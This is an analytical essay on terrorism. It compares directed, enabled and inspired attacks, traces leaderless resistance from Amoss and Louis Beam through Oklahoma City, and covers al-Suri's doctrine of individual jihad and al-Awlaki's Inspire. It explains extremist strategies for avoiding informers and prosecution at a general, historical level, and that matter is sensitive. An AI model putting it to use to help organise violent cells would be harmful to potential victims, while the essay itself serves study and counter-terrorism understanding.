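# Inspired and directed attacks: leaderless resistance and violence by self-starting volunteers

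## What separates a directed attack from an inspired one?

An organisation that wants people killed far from where it operates can choose, train and send attackers, which security services call a directed attack. It can also publish a cause, a set of enemies and perhaps a method, and leave strangers to act on them. An attack that follows is called inspired. Since the 1980s, American white supremacists have argued for leaderless resistance, in which individuals and tiny cells share a cause but take no orders from a common command. Jihadists later developed a doctrine of individual jihad, in which sympathisers attack where they live without joining an organisation. A self-starter is a volunteer who decides for himself to act and picks his own target and time.

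The Paris attacks of 13 November 2015 are the usual example of a directed attack. Gunmen and suicide bombers struck a sports stadium, restaurants and a concert hall in one evening and killed 130 people. The Islamic State, a jihadist group that then ruled large parts of Iraq and Syria, ran the operation from Syria. Nicholas Rasmussen (2017), in *Threats to the Homeland*, his Senate testimony as director of the US National Counterterrorism Center, said the group had sent several operatives into Europe, including at least two of the Paris attackers. They travelled unnoticed among the million or so migrants who crossed from Turkey to Greece that year. PBS's *U.S. Identifies Key Player in ISIS Attacks on Europe* reported that a militant in Syria, known as Abu Ahmad, had a hands-on role in the Paris attacks and the Brussels bombings of March 2016. After the Brussels bombings, Belgian police recovered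 a laptop containing encrypted messages that detailed his involvement.

Two years after the Paris attacks, on 11 December 2017, Akayed Ullah set off a home-made bomb in a pedestrian tunnel by New York's Times Square subway station. No one died. The Justice Department's *Akayed Ullah Sentenced To Life In Prison* lists one commuter with a shrapnel wound to the leg and two who partly lost their hearing. Ullah told investigators that he had acted on behalf of the Islamic State. He had watched its videos but had never been in touch with any of its members.

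The Islamic State (ISIS) broke away from al-Qaeda, the jihadist network that Osama bin Laden founded in the late 1980s and that carried out the attacks of 11 September 2001. In June 2014 ISIS declared a caliphate and demanded that rival groups disband and pledge allegiance to its leader. It had lost its territory by 2019. The American white-power movement is more loosely organised than either group. It is made up of Klansmen, neo-Nazis, skinheads and part of the militia scene, with no common leadership, and many of its members came to see the federal government as the enemy. Palmer, McCabe and colleagues (2025), in *Global Terrorism Threat Assessment 2025*, judged domestic terrorism, a much wider category than this movement, a greater threat to the United States than international terrorist organisations.

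### Three labels on one scale

Rasmussen told the senators that attacks fall on a spectrum from inspired to enabled to directed. In an inspired attack, the group claims responsibility although the attackers had no direct ties to it. In an enabled attack, the group contacts individuals through secure communications to prompt them to act. A directed attack has direct support from the group's base, which in 2017 meant Iraq and Syria. Elsewhere he said the difference is how much of the attack the group supports. He called enabled attacks "the messy middle" and said that a group directing an attack supports all or nearly all aspects of it.

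Those definitions fit one group at one moment, but they generalise easily. In a directed attack, an organisation trained, tasked or sent the perpetrators. In an enabled attack, a volunteer received advice, encouragement or money from an organisation's members, usually online. In an inspired attack, somebody acted in a movement's name without known contact with its organisation or support from it. That label can change if investigators get into a phone and find contact or support. On the day of the New York bombing, Rasmussen would not commit himself on the case, and said in PBS News Hour's *Counterterrorism chief says ISIS adapting to inspire, not control attacks* that such stories "always have layers".

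The Islamic State's publicists sorted attacks in much the same way. Orton (2017), in *Foreign Terrorist Attacks by the Islamic State, 2002-2016*, quotes a 2016 issue of the group's magazine *Dar al-Islam* that describes three levels of involvement, from the "classical" attack, which the top leadership orders and organises, to the isolated act of someone with no direct contact with the group. The publicists acknowledged that the boundaries were "necessarily arbitrary".

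Officials do not all draw the lines between directed, enabled and inspired attacks in the same place. British police guidance on the ProtectUK website treats a fighter who trains in Syria and then attacks at home as a possible case of enabling, since he may choose the target and method himself. Mullins (2017), in *Lone-actor vs. Remote-Controlled Jihadi Terrorism*, describes one such man, who shot four people dead at the Jewish Museum in Brussels in 2014, as a lone operative of the Islamic State. Mullins prefers four tiers to three, and James Comey, as FBI director, doubted that the split between directed and inspired was still useful. The labels still have some use, but they are better read as points on a scale of contact with the group than as separate categories.

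The number of attackers also does not determine where an attack falls on the scale. The Brussels gunman attacked alone but had trained with an organisation. Rasmussen classed the married couple who killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in 2015 among the homegrown extremists whom propaganda reaches. An attacker can be in contact with an organisation's members without being under their control. The army psychiatrist who shot 13 people dead at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009 had been in touch with a well-known al-Qaeda preacher, but as far as Mullins could tell, they discussed whether violence was justified and never planned any.

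### What the organisation supplies, and what it leaves to the volunteer

An attack needs a motive, some sense of permission, a target, skill, money and, if it is to serve a cause, publicity. Many attacks also need companions. The less directed an attack is, the more of these the volunteer has to find for himself.

| | Directed | Enabled | Inspired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | The volunteer's own, hardened by life among fighters | The volunteer's own, kept up by a coach's encouragement | The volunteer's own, fed by propaganda |
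| Permission | An order or assignment | Personal approval by message | A general call to anyone listening |
| Target | Usually the organisation's choice | The coach suggests, the volunteer usually decides | The volunteer's choice |
| Skill | Training, often in a camp | Remote advice | Whatever the volunteer knows or can learn |
| Money | The organisation's | Mostly the volunteer's, sometimes with help | The volunteer's |
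| Companions | A team the organisation assembles | Often nobody but the distant coach | Whomever the volunteer can persuade |
| Publicity | The organisation plans it | The organisation can prepare it with the volunteer | The volunteer must signal his allegiance and hope for a claim |

Directed and inspired attackers differ least in motive. Even the men an organisation sends have usually volunteered for something first. The Combating Terrorism Center's *The Islamic State's External Operations and the French-Belgian Nexus* describes a unit of mostly Belgian and French fighters in Syria, several of whom showed an early interest in attacks abroad. One returnee said part of his circle was inclined to go home and commit them. The organisation added the other features of a directed attack. PBS's *U.S. Identifies ISIS Planner in Attacks on Europe* reported that the unit behind the Paris and Brussels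 attacks consisted largely of young Europeans, so the planners had people who knew the countries they were to attack. Jean-Charles Brisard, a French terrorism analyst who studied the unit, told PBS that such plots were "more a team process than a single mastermind's plan", with planners and organisers who might change from one project to the next.

Ullah had no such team. He was angry about American foreign policy in the Middle East, and he took his permission from an Islamic State video that told supporters to attack at home if they could not travel. He chose the target himself. According to *U.S. v. Ullah and the Problem With the 'Lone Wolf'* (Beck, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), he had seen a television interview in which a commuter said the group's threats did not frighten him, and he went to the place where he believed the interview had happened. He built the bomb alone in his apartment.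 The Second Circuit's appeal ruling, *United States of America v. Ullah* (2026), notes that nothing suggested the Islamic State had produced the instructions he used. He also handled the publicity, posting one of the group's slogans on Facebook that morning so that the group would know he was attacking on its behalf.

Enabled attacks fall between directed and inspired ones, and the help a volunteer receives varies a good deal. HSToday describes "virtually planned" plots, in which Islamic State operatives known to researchers as virtual planners guide a perpetrator through sustained online communication without ever having trained or fought alongside him. Most offered encouragement and advice. In at least one Indian case that Mullins cites, the help included arranging access to weapons, but by 2017 he knew of no clearly documented Western case of this.

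### Is a public call an order?

The main question in Ullah's appeal was whether a broadcast can count as direction. American law makes it a crime to give "material support" to a group that the government has designated a foreign terrorist organisation. A person can commit the crime by supplying himself as "personnel", but only if he is to work under the organisation's "direction or control". The statute exempts anyone who acts "entirely independently" to advance the group's goals. A jury had convicted Ullah on this count and five others. In April 2026 the Second Circuit reversed the material-support conviction by two votes to one, but his life sentences for the bombing itself stand.

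The majority accepted that the Islamic State wanted people to do what Ullah did, and that he did it to further the group's strategy. But it found that the group had not directed him, because the group did not know he existed, did not expect him to hear its messages, and could do nothing if he ignored them. A person can believe he is a group's soldier without being under its command. The majority added that nobody can knowingly advance a group's goals without having learned what they are, so if exposure to its messages were enough to make a person its agent, the exemption for independent actors would protect no one.

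Judge Steven Menashi dissented. By Beck and colleagues' account, he argued that a video calling for attacks is a direction just as a private message is, and that the statute does not require direct contact. An expert had testified at trial that the Islamic State gets attacks carried out by issuing public calls, and Ullah attacked because the group had told its supporters to. Beck and colleagues, three of them former federal prosecutors, agree with Menashi. They fear that investigators will lose a legal ground for intervening early against people who never contact a group. They also point to another appeals court, the Seventh Circuit, which upheld the conviction of a student who wrote software to spread Islamic State propaganda after watching the group's public appeals for such help. By July 2026, both the government and Ullah's lawyers had asked the full Second Circuit to rehear the case.

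The dissent is right that the video helped to cause the attack, but causing an attack is different from controlling it. To tell the two ends of the scale apart, it is more useful to ask, as the majority did, what happens if the volunteer does nothing. An expert at Ullah's trial testified that foreigners who join the Islamic State in the war zone submit to its orders completely, typically on pain of death. Ullah, by contrast, could have stayed at home that morning without anyone in Syria noticing.

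### The trade-off

A group that broadcasts gives up that hold over people but can reach many more of them. A video costs the same to make whether ten people watch it or ten million, and even a tiny response rate can produce attacks. The group also needs no safe route into the target country. Rasmussen told the senators that the Islamic State had not managed to repeat the Paris method of infiltration for more than a year, probably because of tighter borders and better information sharing. In his last public statement, the group's spokesman, Abu Muhammad al-Adnani, encouraged American supporters to attack at home instead of travelling, which Rasmussen took as a sign that the group knew how hard it was to get operatives into the United States.

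Inspired attacks also give the police less to find. HuffPost's *Inspired or Directed* points out that the money, coordination and training a directed attack requires leave a trail, and ProtectUK adds that long planning raises the risk of detection. A self-starter may have no handler whose messages an agency could intercept and no cell for an informer to join, but he may still give himself away by telling people what he intends.

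Directed attacks are rare in tallies of completed attacks. NCTC, DHS and FBI's *Foreign Terrorist–Inspired, –Enabled, and –Directed Attacks in the United States Since 9/11* (2023) counts only three in more than two decades. In CSIS's *The Global Terrorism Landscape*, the acting head of the National Counterterrorism Center said that homegrown extremists who were inspired or enabled carried out 45 of 49 attacks. However, Mullins cites research finding that most recent plots in Europe had some connection to the Islamic State and that the authorities stopped most of those. Tallies of completed attacks therefore understate how often organisations try to direct them.

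An organisation that relies on broadcast appeals cannot select, train or steer the people who respond. Its appeals reach capable and incapable people alike, and it learns who has acted when everyone else does. It cannot correct a bad choice of target or be sure of getting credit for an attack. The Islamic State used its magazine *Dabiq* to ask attackers in the West to name the group, saying the press would otherwise make their attacks look like random killings. Claims of responsibility can partly make up for this later. Rasmussen thought they probably gave "a greater impression of control" over attacks in the West.

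Other attacks fit this trade-off less neatly than Paris and New York do. On the American government's list, the two directed attempts to destroy airliners bound for the United States, in December 2001 and December 2009, killed nobody. An inspired gunman at a nightclub in Orlando, Florida, killed 49 people in June 2016.

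## Did leaderless resistance work for the American far right?

American white supremacists borrowed the idea of leaderless resistance from Ulius Amoss, a spy who had wanted it used in Eastern Europe. Amoss held senior posts in the Office of Strategic Services, the American wartime intelligence agency. After his discharge in 1946, he set up a private intelligence service, which *Global Private Eye Serves 'Thrills' to His 1000 Clients* (Pollard, 1953) profiled in the Washington Post.

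According to Mareš (2020), in *Leaderless Resistance*, Amoss worried about informers and was troubled most by the case of Freedom and Independence, a Polish underground organisation. Polish secret police had taken over its leadership and used it to deceive the CIA between 1948 and 1952, which led to the loss of hundreds of anti-communist activists. Communist agents inside exile groups also betrayed parachutists whom the Americans had trained in West Germany. Amoss concluded that large secret organisations could no longer stay secret. He wanted Western intelligence to spread ideas among the soldiers and civilians of the Soviet bloc and leave them to resist on their own. "We need leading ideas," he wrote, and he expected those ideas to produce leaders in time. He therefore saw the lack of leaders as temporary, and the resistance he proposed had the backing of a superpower.

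According to Mareš, Amoss wrote his essay in 1953 for readers in American intelligence, and his newsletter reprinted it for the public on 17 April 1962. Louis Beam, the Klansman who later made the idea famous, apparently mistook the date of the reprint for the date of the original. He wrote that Amoss first set it down that day, but the University of Oregon Libraries' *Ulius L. Amoss papers* records Amoss's death on 9 November 1961. Beam also wrote that Amoss was mainly worried about a communist takeover of the United States, and later accounts have repeated that too.

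The American neo-Nazi Joseph Tommasi may have arrived at the method separately. He led the National Socialist Liberation Front, an openly terrorist offshoot of the party formerly called the American Nazi Party. The historian Jeffrey Kaplan, in an article also called *Leaderless Resistance*, traces the method to Tommasi's group in the early 1970s and credits Beam with the first full definition. According to the encyclopaedia entry *National Socialist Liberation Front*, Kaplan names Tommasi as the group's founder, but the researcher Spencer Sunshine rejects this. Sunshine (2024), in *Neo-Nazi Terrorism and Countercultural Fascism*, finds that neo-Nazi quarrels of the 1970s also gave rise to *Siege*, James Mason's book in praise of terrorism, which a new wave of neo-Nazis treats as a bible. Tommasi was murdered in 1975. Beam credited only Amoss, so it is hard to know whether Tommasi influenced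 him.

### Beam's argument

Beam had been a helicopter gunner in Vietnam and then the Klan's leader in Texas. In the early 1980s he moved to Aryan Nations, a neo-Nazi organisation with a compound in Idaho. He published his essay in a Klan newsletter in 1983 and again in February 1992 in his own magazine, *The Seditionist*. The circulating text is marked "written in 1983" but mentions events of 1987 and 1991, so he must have reworked it.

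In *Leaderless Resistance*, Beam (1992) argues that the pyramid structure common to armies and companies, with a leader at the top and a chain of command below, is suicidal for a movement fighting a modern state. Surveillance can reveal the chain of command, and an informer can destroy everything below his own level and often much above it.

The usual remedy is to split the organisation into cells whose members do not know each other. Beam accepts that this worked for the communists, since the police could break one cell without reaching the next. But he says their cells depended on a headquarters for direction and money, and on outside support. His movement had none of these, so he rejects the ordinary cell system too.

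This leaves the "phantom cell", a tiny group or a single person who reports to nobody. Instead of receiving orders, members follow the same news and propaganda through newspapers, leaflets and computers. Each person acts when he thinks the time has come or when somebody else's attack prompts him, and is responsible for acquiring his own skills. The government faces a great many small targets, and infiltrating one cell cannot bring down a large part of the movement.

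Leaderless resistance depends on Beam's assumption that people in any movement share an outlook, know the same philosophy and generally react to events in similar ways. He calls this "certainly true". If he is right, members don't need orders because they would all do the same thing anyway, but otherwise the movement has only scattered armed people who each do whatever occurs to them. Beam's only real evidence is the committees of correspondence, the bodies through which American colonists organised against British rule. By his own account, those committees passed information to one another and had an action arm, the Sons of Liberty, which made them considerably more organised than the phantom cells he proposes.

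Some of Beam's comrades opposed leaderless resistance. Gartenstein-Ross and Gruen (2010), in *Leadership vs. Leaderless Resistance*, name William Pierce, who led the neo-Nazi National Alliance, as the most prominent opponent. Tim Bishop of Aryan Nations cited "prison mail" as his evidence against the idea, saying that fifty people would go fifty different ways and many would end up in prison. Tom Metzger, a former Klansman who supported Beam, told Gartenstein-Ross and Gruen that the cells would know when to act. He compared this to the "hundredth monkey" effect, in which a habit supposedly spreads by itself once enough monkeys have picked it up, though the man who popularised that story later had to admit it was false.

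### Informers, racketeering charges and lawsuits

Beam had practical reasons to distrust organisations. In 1981 his Texas Klan harassed Vietnamese refugees who fished for shrimp in Galveston Bay, and the fishermen sued. The court ordered the Klan to stop, and in 1982 it permanently barred the Klan and its paramilitary wing from military training. The injunctions closed five training camps, according to *Louis Beam*, a profile by the Southern Poverty Law Center, the civil-rights group that represented the fishermen. Plaintiffs can sue an organisation's officers and take its property, and *Founding Fathers of the Modern American Neo-Nazi Movement* (Lewis and Ingram, 2023) describes how the fear of such suits made Klan groups wary of forming chapters, naming officers and expanding across state lines.

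Criminal law posed a similar danger. Racketeering law lets prosecutors charge the members of a criminal enterprise together for a pattern of crimes, so the organisation becomes part of the evidence. The Order was a white supremacist gang that robbed armoured cars and murdered a Jewish radio host. After its leader died in a shootout in December 1984, a federal grand jury indicted 24 of its members. All but one pleaded guilty or were convicted, and that one was already facing life in prison for killing a state trooper. The government later charged more than 75 people in the wider movement.

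Prosecutors then targeted the movement's leaders. In April 1987 a grand jury at Fort Smith, Arkansas, indicted Beam, the Aryan Nations leader Richard Butler and 12 others, most of them for seditious conspiracy, an agreement to overthrow the government by force. The prosecution said they had formed the plot at an Aryan Nations congress in 1983. It showed the jury stolen military weapons and called witnesses who said the movement had declared a race war. *Louis Beam*, a report by the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which monitors antisemitism and extremism, lists a firebombing at a Jewish community centre and the theft of more than $4 million among the alleged crimes. Beam fled to Mexico, where police captured him after a shootout, and he then defended himself in court. On 7 April 1988, after seven weeks of testimony, an all-white jury acquitted every defendant.

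The movement probably did not get the idea of doing without leaders from the Fort Smith trial, because Beam's first version of it appeared four years before the indictment and before the racketeering cases. Of the legal troubles described here, only the fishermen's suit came earlier. The trial ended in a defeat for the government, and the racketeering convictions hurt the movement far more. Fort Smith mostly helped Beam's reputation. After the trial he started *The Seditionist*, which took its name from the charge that had failed.

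The essay found its audience in October 1992, when some 160 people met at Estes Park, Colorado. Federal agents had shot dead the wife and son of Randy Weaver, a white separatist, during a siege at Ruby Ridge, Idaho. Beam spoke at the meeting, and the organiser, a preacher named Pete Peters, printed the essay in his report of it. Gartenstein-Ross and Gruen quote George Michael, a scholar of the movement, who thinks the meeting did more than any other event to popularise leaderless resistance.

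In theory, the doctrine protects against each of the legal threats. Informers have no group to join, and plaintiffs have no compound to seize. Prosecutors who want to prove a conspiracy need an agreement, and strangers who have read the same magazine have not made one. Garfinkel (2003), in *Leaderless resistance today*, points out that the doctrine also benefits the propagandist, who can name the enemies, leave the violence to others and plead free speech. Garfinkel suspects that Beam was designing this position for himself. But he also cites a federal appeals court's ruling on the "Nuremberg Files", a website that listed abortion doctors, as a sign that a writer whose words amount to a "true threat" may have to pay damages to victims.

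### The doctrine in practice

Beam himself never practised leaderless resistance. He published the first version of his essay on it in the newsletter of a hierarchical organisation, and a few months later he was a main speaker at the Aryan Nations congress. As late as 1995 he looked likely to succeed Butler as head of Aryan Nations, which was as hierarchical as any group in the movement.

It is hard to tell which attacks the doctrine of leaderless resistance inspired, because a man may also attack alone for lack of accomplices. Michael's list of 16 cases of leaderless resistance includes some of the deadliest right-wing violence in the country. But two of the men on it, each with at least 13 victims, had begun killing by 1980, so they cannot have been following an essay from 1983. Michael himself calls the concept largely "a construct of academic scholars and journalists", who use it to find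 a plan behind violence that is often sporadic and disorganised.

Alex Curtis, a propagandist in San Diego, is a better test because he definitely believed in leaderless resistance. He preached that the movement should consist of a public propaganda arm and a second tier of "lone wolves". He also led a cell of five people that vandalised synagogues and harassed local officials. In 1998 the FBI and the city's police opened an investigation called Operation Lone Wolf. One informant, who was facing a criminal case, gave evidence against Curtis, and another befriended a member of the cell. That was enough to justify a wiretap, and Curtis pleaded guilty after an indictment in November 2000. So a cell small enough to fit the doctrine could still be infiltrated. Beam had promised only that the damage would stop at one cell. Nothing in Gartenstein-Ross and Gruen's account suggests that it spread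 further, although this cell's leader was one of the doctrine's best-known advocates.

Eric Rudolph, who bombed the 1996 Atlanta Olympics, several abortion clinics and a gay bar, was much better at avoiding capture. He attended no rallies, published nothing before his arrest and stayed free for five years. But he denies belonging to the white separatist movement, so the man who best fits the model of leaderless resistance may not have been acting for the movement.

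In 1998 Aryan Nations guards shot at a passing woman's car, ran it off the road and assaulted her and her son. She won $6.3 million in a civil suit, and Butler lost the compound. After he died in 2004, several factions claimed the group's name. One of them, led by August Kreis, was based in a trailer in South Carolina and had perhaps a dozen followers. In 2007 Kreis announced a "historic decision" that Aryan Nations would adopt leaderless resistance, though its website continued to ask for donations.

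### Oklahoma City

On 19 April 1995 Timothy McVeigh, a Gulf War veteran, bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City and killed 168 people. Terry Nichols, whom he knew from the army, had helped him prepare, and courts convicted them both. Another army friend, Michael Fortier, knew of the plan. He later testified for the prosecution and went to prison, in part for failing to warn the authorities.

The attack was close in form to what Beam described. Two men with a shared enemy chose the target themselves, and no one has shown that a leader ordered the attack. Prosecutors charged none of the movement's leaders, whom the doctrine was meant to protect. Fortier's part fits less well, because Beam's scheme depends on outsiders not knowing what a cell intends. Fortier was an outsider who knew, and the plot survived because he kept quiet.

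It is less clear whether McVeigh was acting on the doctrine. Lewis and Ingram write that he took Beam's lessons to heart, and they cite McVeigh's defence lawyer, who claimed that his client had read the essay and that Beam was "very important to him". That is fairly weak evidence, since a defence lawyer has good reason to point to other people's influence. The ADL agrees that the bombing appeared to follow the lone-wolf model but knows of no evidence linking Beam to the crime. McVeigh was also devoted to *The Turner Diaries*, Pierce's novel of white revolution, in which a disciplined underground army does the fighting.

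Kaplan also questions whether the bombing fit Beam's strategy. Beam imagined a great many small cells wearing the government down, whereas a single enormous bomb looks more like an attempt to start a mass uprising. If that was the aim, it failed badly. J. M. Berger, a researcher on extremism, notes that McVeigh hoped to inspire a revolution but produced "condemnation and loathing". Far fewer cells followed his example than Beam's theory predicts. Mareš finds that the doctrine had little effect on violence for the next twenty years, and that the bombing is nearly always the attack people cite from that period.

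The historian Kathleen Belew told the podcast Democracy in Danger (2020) that people often misunderstand the Oklahoma City bombing. She sees it as part of the history of an organised movement, and thinks that people who describe it as the work of a few isolated men are accepting the movement's own cover story.

### Failure or disguise?

Belew's wider argument is the most serious challenge to the view that leaderless resistance is a sign of weakness. She told Wiener, in *The White Power Movement From Reagan to Trump*, that the separate groups of the white power movement had come together as a coalition in the late 1970s, after the Vietnam War. Leaderless resistance was one of the coalition's main tactics, meant to frustrate infiltration and prosecution. In Boston Review, she says the strategy let activists "disguise the extent of their organizing".

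Much of the evidence from the 1980s supports her argument. In 1984 Beam and Aryan Nations set up a computer bulletin board that linked activists, published lists of enemies and awarded points for killing different kinds of people. The Order handed out Beam's book to its members and passed some of its stolen money to other groups. Despite their talk of phantom cells, these people knew each other and shared writings and money.

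Garfinkel, by contrast, says that a movement adopting leaderless resistance is making "an admission of failure", a last effort to keep its struggle alive against overwhelming opposition. He grants that such a movement is hard to infiltrate and can sustain a campaign of property damage with occasional deaths. But he argues that politics requires people to organise and make decisions together, which leaderless resistance gives them no way to do. He also does not expect the violence to moderate with time, because nobody can negotiate for the movement or call a halt. Beam partly agreed, calling the doctrine "a child of necessity".

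The two views are easier to reconcile than they appear, because Belew describes how the movement was built and Garfinkel describes what the doctrine could achieve. A network of friends and donors can exist behind attacks that nobody ordered, and it can still fail to get what it wants. Belew's evidence does weaken the claim that the doctrine worked, though. If the violence of the 1980s came from people who had met at congresses and trained in camps, then the old organisations were responsible for much of it, and the real test of the doctrine came later, when those organisations had collapsed. But people who knew each other were not necessarily acting under orders. The Fort Smith jury heard the case for a coordinated plot at length and did not convict, although the verdict of an all-white jury in Arkansas in 1988 does not settle whether white supremacists had conspired.

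Berger writes about that later period in *The Strategy of Violent White Supremacy Is Evolving* (2019), an article for The Atlantic that Defense One republished. He argues that leaderless resistance failed but that the internet has given it a second chance. Beam needed sympathisers to receive the same news and draw the same conclusions, and in 1992 a small magazine could not reach many people. On social media and anonymous message boards, many minor figures can influence one another all day without one or two dominant leaders. Berger calls this distributed leadership and thinks it is harder to combat than ordinary leadership. Kaplan (2022) makes a similar point in *No Longer Alone*. He calls Beam "tactically prescient" but thinks the idea became workable only with home computers and Windows 95.

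Berger is still far from saying that leaderless resistance now works. He doubts that "resistance" is the right word, since white nationalists were getting more of what they wanted from ordinary politics in 2019 than they had in decades, and massacres put that at risk. Leonard Weinberg's *Lone Wolf Attacks Prove Louis Beam Was Right About "Leaderless Resistance"* appeared in Fair Observer on the same day as Berger's article, 7 August 2019, days after a gunman attacked shoppers in El Paso, Texas. Weinberg thought Beam was right because the FBI and the police evidently could not identify such attackers in advance. He judges the doctrine by whether attackers can strike without being stopped, while Berger judges it by whether the cause gains anything, so both can be right. But Beam offered his readers victory over the federal government, so Berger's standard is fairer, and by that standard the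 doctrine has failed.

It is unclear whether the recent attackers belong to Beam's tradition. Mareš argues that naming an earlier killer as an inspiration is not enough to make an attack leaderless resistance, because the attacker may not think of himself as part of any resistance. GNET (2022), a research network on extremism and technology, is more inclined to see the attacks as following Beam's blueprint. One of its examples is a teenager who drifted between ideologies online until two attacks in 2019 settled his views. He declared that his enemies were Jews and the government he believed they controlled, but he attacked gay people, a target one would not expect from Beam's assumption about shared judgement.

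## Why did jihadist strategists turn to individual attacks?

Beam's nearest jihadist counterpart is Mustafa Setmariam Nasar, a Syrian who wrote as Abu Musab al-Suri. He argued from defeats, most of which he had seen as an insider, while Beam relied on a loose comparison with the American colonists. In 2000 al-Suri was already teaching individual attacks at his own training camp in Afghanistan. After the Taliban fell he went into hiding and wrote *The Call to Global Islamic Resistance*, a 1,600-page book that reached jihadist websites around the end of 2004. Pakistani agents caught him in Quetta in late 2005 and handed him to the CIA.

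### The defeats al-Suri studied

In 1980 al-Suri dropped out of an engineering degree to join the Combatant Vanguard, an offshoot of the Muslim Brotherhood that was fighting the Syrian government. The army crushed the uprising in February 1982, and more than ten thousand people died in the city of Hama. Adam Shatz, who reviewed Brynjar Lia's biography of al-Suri for the London Review of Books, writes that al-Suri was in Baghdad at the time, waiting to join an offensive that never came. Al-Suri later wrote a 900-page account of what had gone wrong.

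In the mid-1990s he worked in London on the newsletter of the Armed Islamic Group, the most brutal faction in Algeria's civil war. He did not know that Algerian military intelligence had agents inside the group, who were probably encouraging its attacks in France to discredit the Islamist opposition. He left after the group began executing its own leaders. Back in Afghanistan, he warned bin Laden that fixed camps were easy to hit. In August 1998, after al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa, cruise missiles struck six suspected camps.

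Al-Suri concluded that the *tanzim*, the secret organisation with a chain of command, had outlived its use. The main reason, according to Lia in Terrorism Monitor's *Al-Suri’s Doctrines for Decentralized Jihadi Training*, was that one captured member put the whole organisation at risk. Cruickshank and Hage Ali (2006), in *Abu Musab Al Suri*, describe more than twenty hours of videotaped lectures from the summer of 2000. In one lecture, al-Suri draws al-Qaeda's cells on a blackboard to show how easily police could trace them all back to one leader.

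Al-Suri made the same argument against hierarchical organisations as Beam, but he added a point about recruitment. He told his class that some young Muslims were afraid to join a secret organisation because someone else's mistake could lead the authorities to them. Others did not want to join anything and did not know how to act on their beliefs alone. Beam mainly wanted to protect people already in the movement, while al-Suri also wanted to draw in the much larger number who would never join an organisation. He often said that the struggle belonged to the whole Islamic nation and not to an elite.

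He had doubts about training camps even while al-Qaeda had them. Tens of thousands of men had trained in Afghanistan since the 1980s, and many went home with no intention of fighting. "People come to us with empty heads and leave us with empty heads," he said in the late 1990s. He thought the will to fight mattered more than skill with weapons, and that recruits should absorb the ideology first. He wanted training to move into homes and neighbourhoods across the Muslim world.

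Al-Suri had the idea of individual attacks before the American invasion of Afghanistan in 2001, but the invasion removed the alternative. He estimated that it killed 80 per cent of al-Qaeda's cadres. *Exploring the Role of Instructional Material in AQAP's Inspire and ISIS' Rumiyah* (Reed and Ingram, 2017) cites research showing that al-Qaeda could no longer bring in large numbers of unskilled recruits, train them and send them out again, so bin Laden's aides turned to spreading what they knew over the internet. Al-Suri praised the attacks of 11 September in public, but his book lists the destruction of the Taliban's state among their harmful consequences.

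### "System, not organisation"

Al-Suri summed up his alternative in the slogan *nizam, la tanzim*, meaning "system, not organisation". The system would be a template that anybody could take up, alone or with a few trusted friends. No organisation would run operations, and commanders would exist only inside each small cell. The movement's leaders would offer "general guidance" but have no direct tie to the people acting on it. In *Al-Suri’s Adaptation of Fourth Generation Warfare Doctrine*, Black (2006) compares this to an army in which soldiers know what the commander wants and work out the rest themselves. Al-Suri's followers, though, would learn what their leaders wanted from communiqués, web postings and television.

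A common aim, a common doctrine and a programme of self-education were supposed to hold the system together. Al-Suri also wanted a common name, so that scattered attacks would look like one campaign. In a lecture he suggested that a Muslim in Britain who did not want to give up his job or university place could telephone a press agency and claim other people's attacks for the "global Islamic resistance".

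Beam had assumed that his readers already thought alike, whereas al-Suri proposed to teach them a common doctrine. This was more realistic, but it was a lot to expect of a book. Al-Suri also knew how much jihadists disagreed. In an article for the Combating Terrorism Center, Lia describes al-Suri's long quarrel with the movement's Salafists, who insisted on strict imitation of the earliest Muslims and treated other believers as deviants. One of them told al-Suri that non-Salafists could take part in jihad only if Salafists led them "like a herd of cows". Al-Suri complained that such people were at war with nearly every other Islamic school and made a popular resistance impossible. He therefore had more reason to doubt the common doctrine than any other part of his system.

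He still kept some organisation. Black notes that the plan included roaming veterans who would bring inexperienced cells starting money and expertise. The veterans would help the volunteers, but visiting several cells would connect them again, which would help the police. On the scale from inspired to directed, an attack with that kind of help would count as enabled.

Black expected that either the volunteers would follow the guidance and the insurgency would sustain itself, or they would drift so far from it that the leaders would try to rebuild an organisation. He saw an early sign of drift in a 2005 letter in which Ayman al-Zawahiri, bin Laden's deputy, begged the head of al-Qaeda in Iraq to stop filming beheadings. But the recipient commanded his own organisation, so the letter is better evidence that formal ties don't guarantee obedience.

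Al-Suri meant individual attacks to be combined with "open fronts", places where jihadists fought openly from permanent bases. His examples were Bosnia, Chechnya and Afghanistan. Iraq became such a front after the American invasion of 2003, while he was writing the book. A front offered a refuge and drew recruits in a way that isolated attacks could not. But fronts were hard to open and most sympathisers could not reach one, so in practice they could only carry out individual attacks.

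### Al-Awlaki and *Inspire*

Al-Qaeda's core leaders were slow to welcome volunteers they did not control. In *The Spread of its Message* (2017), a study of the group's reach in Britain, Holbrook notes that bin Laden warned of "dangerous consequences" if individuals operated outside the limits the leadership had set. The English-language push for individual jihad came instead from al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula, the network's branch in Yemen, and above all from the Yemeni-American preacher Anwar al-Awlaki.

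Al-Awlaki contributed partly by making an Arabic tradition accessible to listeners who mostly could not read it for themselves. Holbrook examined evidence from 13 British cases between 2004 and 2017, in which 48 people had planned or carried out lethal attacks. Police had found 1,942 different religious, political or ideological publications in their possession, only ten of them in Arabic. No single author or group dominated this mixed material, but al-Awlaki's recordings were among the items that turned up in the most cases. The most widespread title that endorsed violence was his audio version of a medieval book on jihad, in which he explained how its rules applied to modern warfare. He also told the lives of Muhammad and the earlier prophets as gripping stories.

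Al-Awlaki recorded most of this material before he had any direct part in terrorism, so it is hard to call it al-Qaeda propaganda. Without the early recordings, Holbrook's count of al-Qaeda items falls from 291 to 98. Bin Laden was also unsure of al-Awlaki. When the leader of al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch proposed him as its next head, bin Laden refused and asked for more evidence of al-Awlaki's record. None of this seems to have bothered al-Awlaki's audience, and his lectures kept turning up in British cases after his death in September 2011. Holbrook cautions that owning a recording does not prove that someone listened to it, and that many people collected the same material and never planned an attack.

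Al-Awlaki also corresponded with admirers, including the Fort Hood gunman, who discussed with him whether violence was justified. In sermons he could present fighting as a general duty, but correspondence let a listener ask about his own case. Such an exchange already falls somewhere between inspiring an attack and enabling one.

In 2010 al-Awlaki and another American, Samir Khan, started the magazine *Inspire* for the Yemeni branch. It looked lively, addressed readers in the West directly and combined ideology with practical instruction. According to an analysis that Reed and Ingram quote, this mixture was meant to both raise motivation and lower the barriers to terrorism. In al-Suri's terms, the magazine supplied some of the doctrine and the self-education, in instalments that readers might finish. It also named individuals as targets.

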